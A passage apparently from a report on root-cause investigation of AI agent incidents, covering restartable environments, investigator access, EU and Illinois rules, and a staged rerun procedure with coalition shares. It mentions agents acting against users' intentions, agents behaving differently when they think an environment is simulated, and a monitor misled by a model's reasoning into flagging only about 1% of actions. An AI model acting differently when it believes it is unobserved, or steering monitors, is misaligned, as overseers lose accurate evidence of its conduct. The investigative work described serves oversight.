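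The third is an environment that the investigator can restart without affecting anyone. Anthropic's solution, a model that makes up the tool outputs, is safe and cheap. But in incidents like these, the agent's behaviour depends on whether it thinks its environment is real, and the simulated outputs may contain signs that they are fake. Those signs would weaken the evidence of reality in exactly the coalitions that are supposed to include it. Using outputs recorded during the incident avoids this problem as long as the agent repeats its original commands.

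The fourth is access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed in July 2026 that outside investigators should be able to run all the models involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's agreement for the Anthropic incidents lasts eight weeks, with a possible extension, and includes transcripts and conversations with employees.

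#### What the law asks for

Current rules require some of this work, but not Shapley shares. The root cause analysis required by the EU's Code of Practice could include a few shares with an explanation, or a chain of events like the one for Hugging Face. Raza and colleagues list logging among the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but a log that shows what an agent did may still lack the saved states needed for a restart.

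An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These audits will check whether a company follows the rules, not why an agent caused harm. They may still help investigators indirectly, by getting developers used to giving outsiders access. MINT Research describes a pilot in which an outside evaluator tested a Google model without Google seeing the test prompts. The same arrangement would let an investigator test coalitions without the developer knowing which components the investigator suspected.

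Investigators need access to more than public incident reports. Ezell and colleagues point out that these reports rely mostly on public information and leave out details needed to find causes, such as the agent's reasoning and browsing history.

### A staged procedure

Most incidents don't justify hundreds of reruns. METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions by May 2026, and it wants companies to log all such incidents but investigate only the most serious in depth. For those, an investigator can work in stages and stop after answering the question.

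The first stage is to read the trace. *Model Incrimination* recommends drawing hypotheses from the agent's written reasoning, then testing them by changing the environment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues against stopping at the bad action itself, because researchers who have looked more closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic changed its mind in the opposite direction between July and September, so reading the trace can make behaviour seem either worse or more benign than it is.

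If investigators use a language model to help read the trace, they should show it the trace both with and without the agent's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, because mentions of a simulation there led it to conclude that nothing was wrong. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

After reading, and before any reruns, the investigator writes down the decisive action, the groups, their clean versions and the way of judging the outcome. Suppose there are four groups, with 33 continuations for each version, as in the table above for a margin of 0.10:

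| Stage | New versions to test | Continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Restart with nothing changed | 1 | 33 |
| Harmless edit as a control | 1 | 33 |
| Repair one group | 4 | 132 |
| Repair two groups together | 6 | 198 |
| Test the remaining coalitions | 5 | 165 |

If the unchanged restart hardly ever leads to the harmful action, the investigator should find out why before testing any repairs.

The investigator next tries single repairs, which will often be enough. If the harmful action doesn't occur in any of the 33 continuations, the investigator can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 9%. A company that only wants to prevent a recurrence can confirm the repair and stop. If no single repair works, the investigator tries pairs to find a minimal sufficient repair.

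By this point, 11 of the 16 coalitions have results. Calculating the shares requires running the other five, which takes 165 more continuations, a modest addition to work the investigator would have done anyway. If the single repairs have revealed an important component that wasn't on the list, the investigator should revise the list openly and publish the results for both versions.

The published result should include the rate for every coalition, each share with its margin of error, and the decision point the shares refer to. It should also give the shares for other joining orders or the results of a priority sweep. The investigator shouldn't rank one group above another if their order changes across these results, or if the difference between their shares is no larger than its margin of error.
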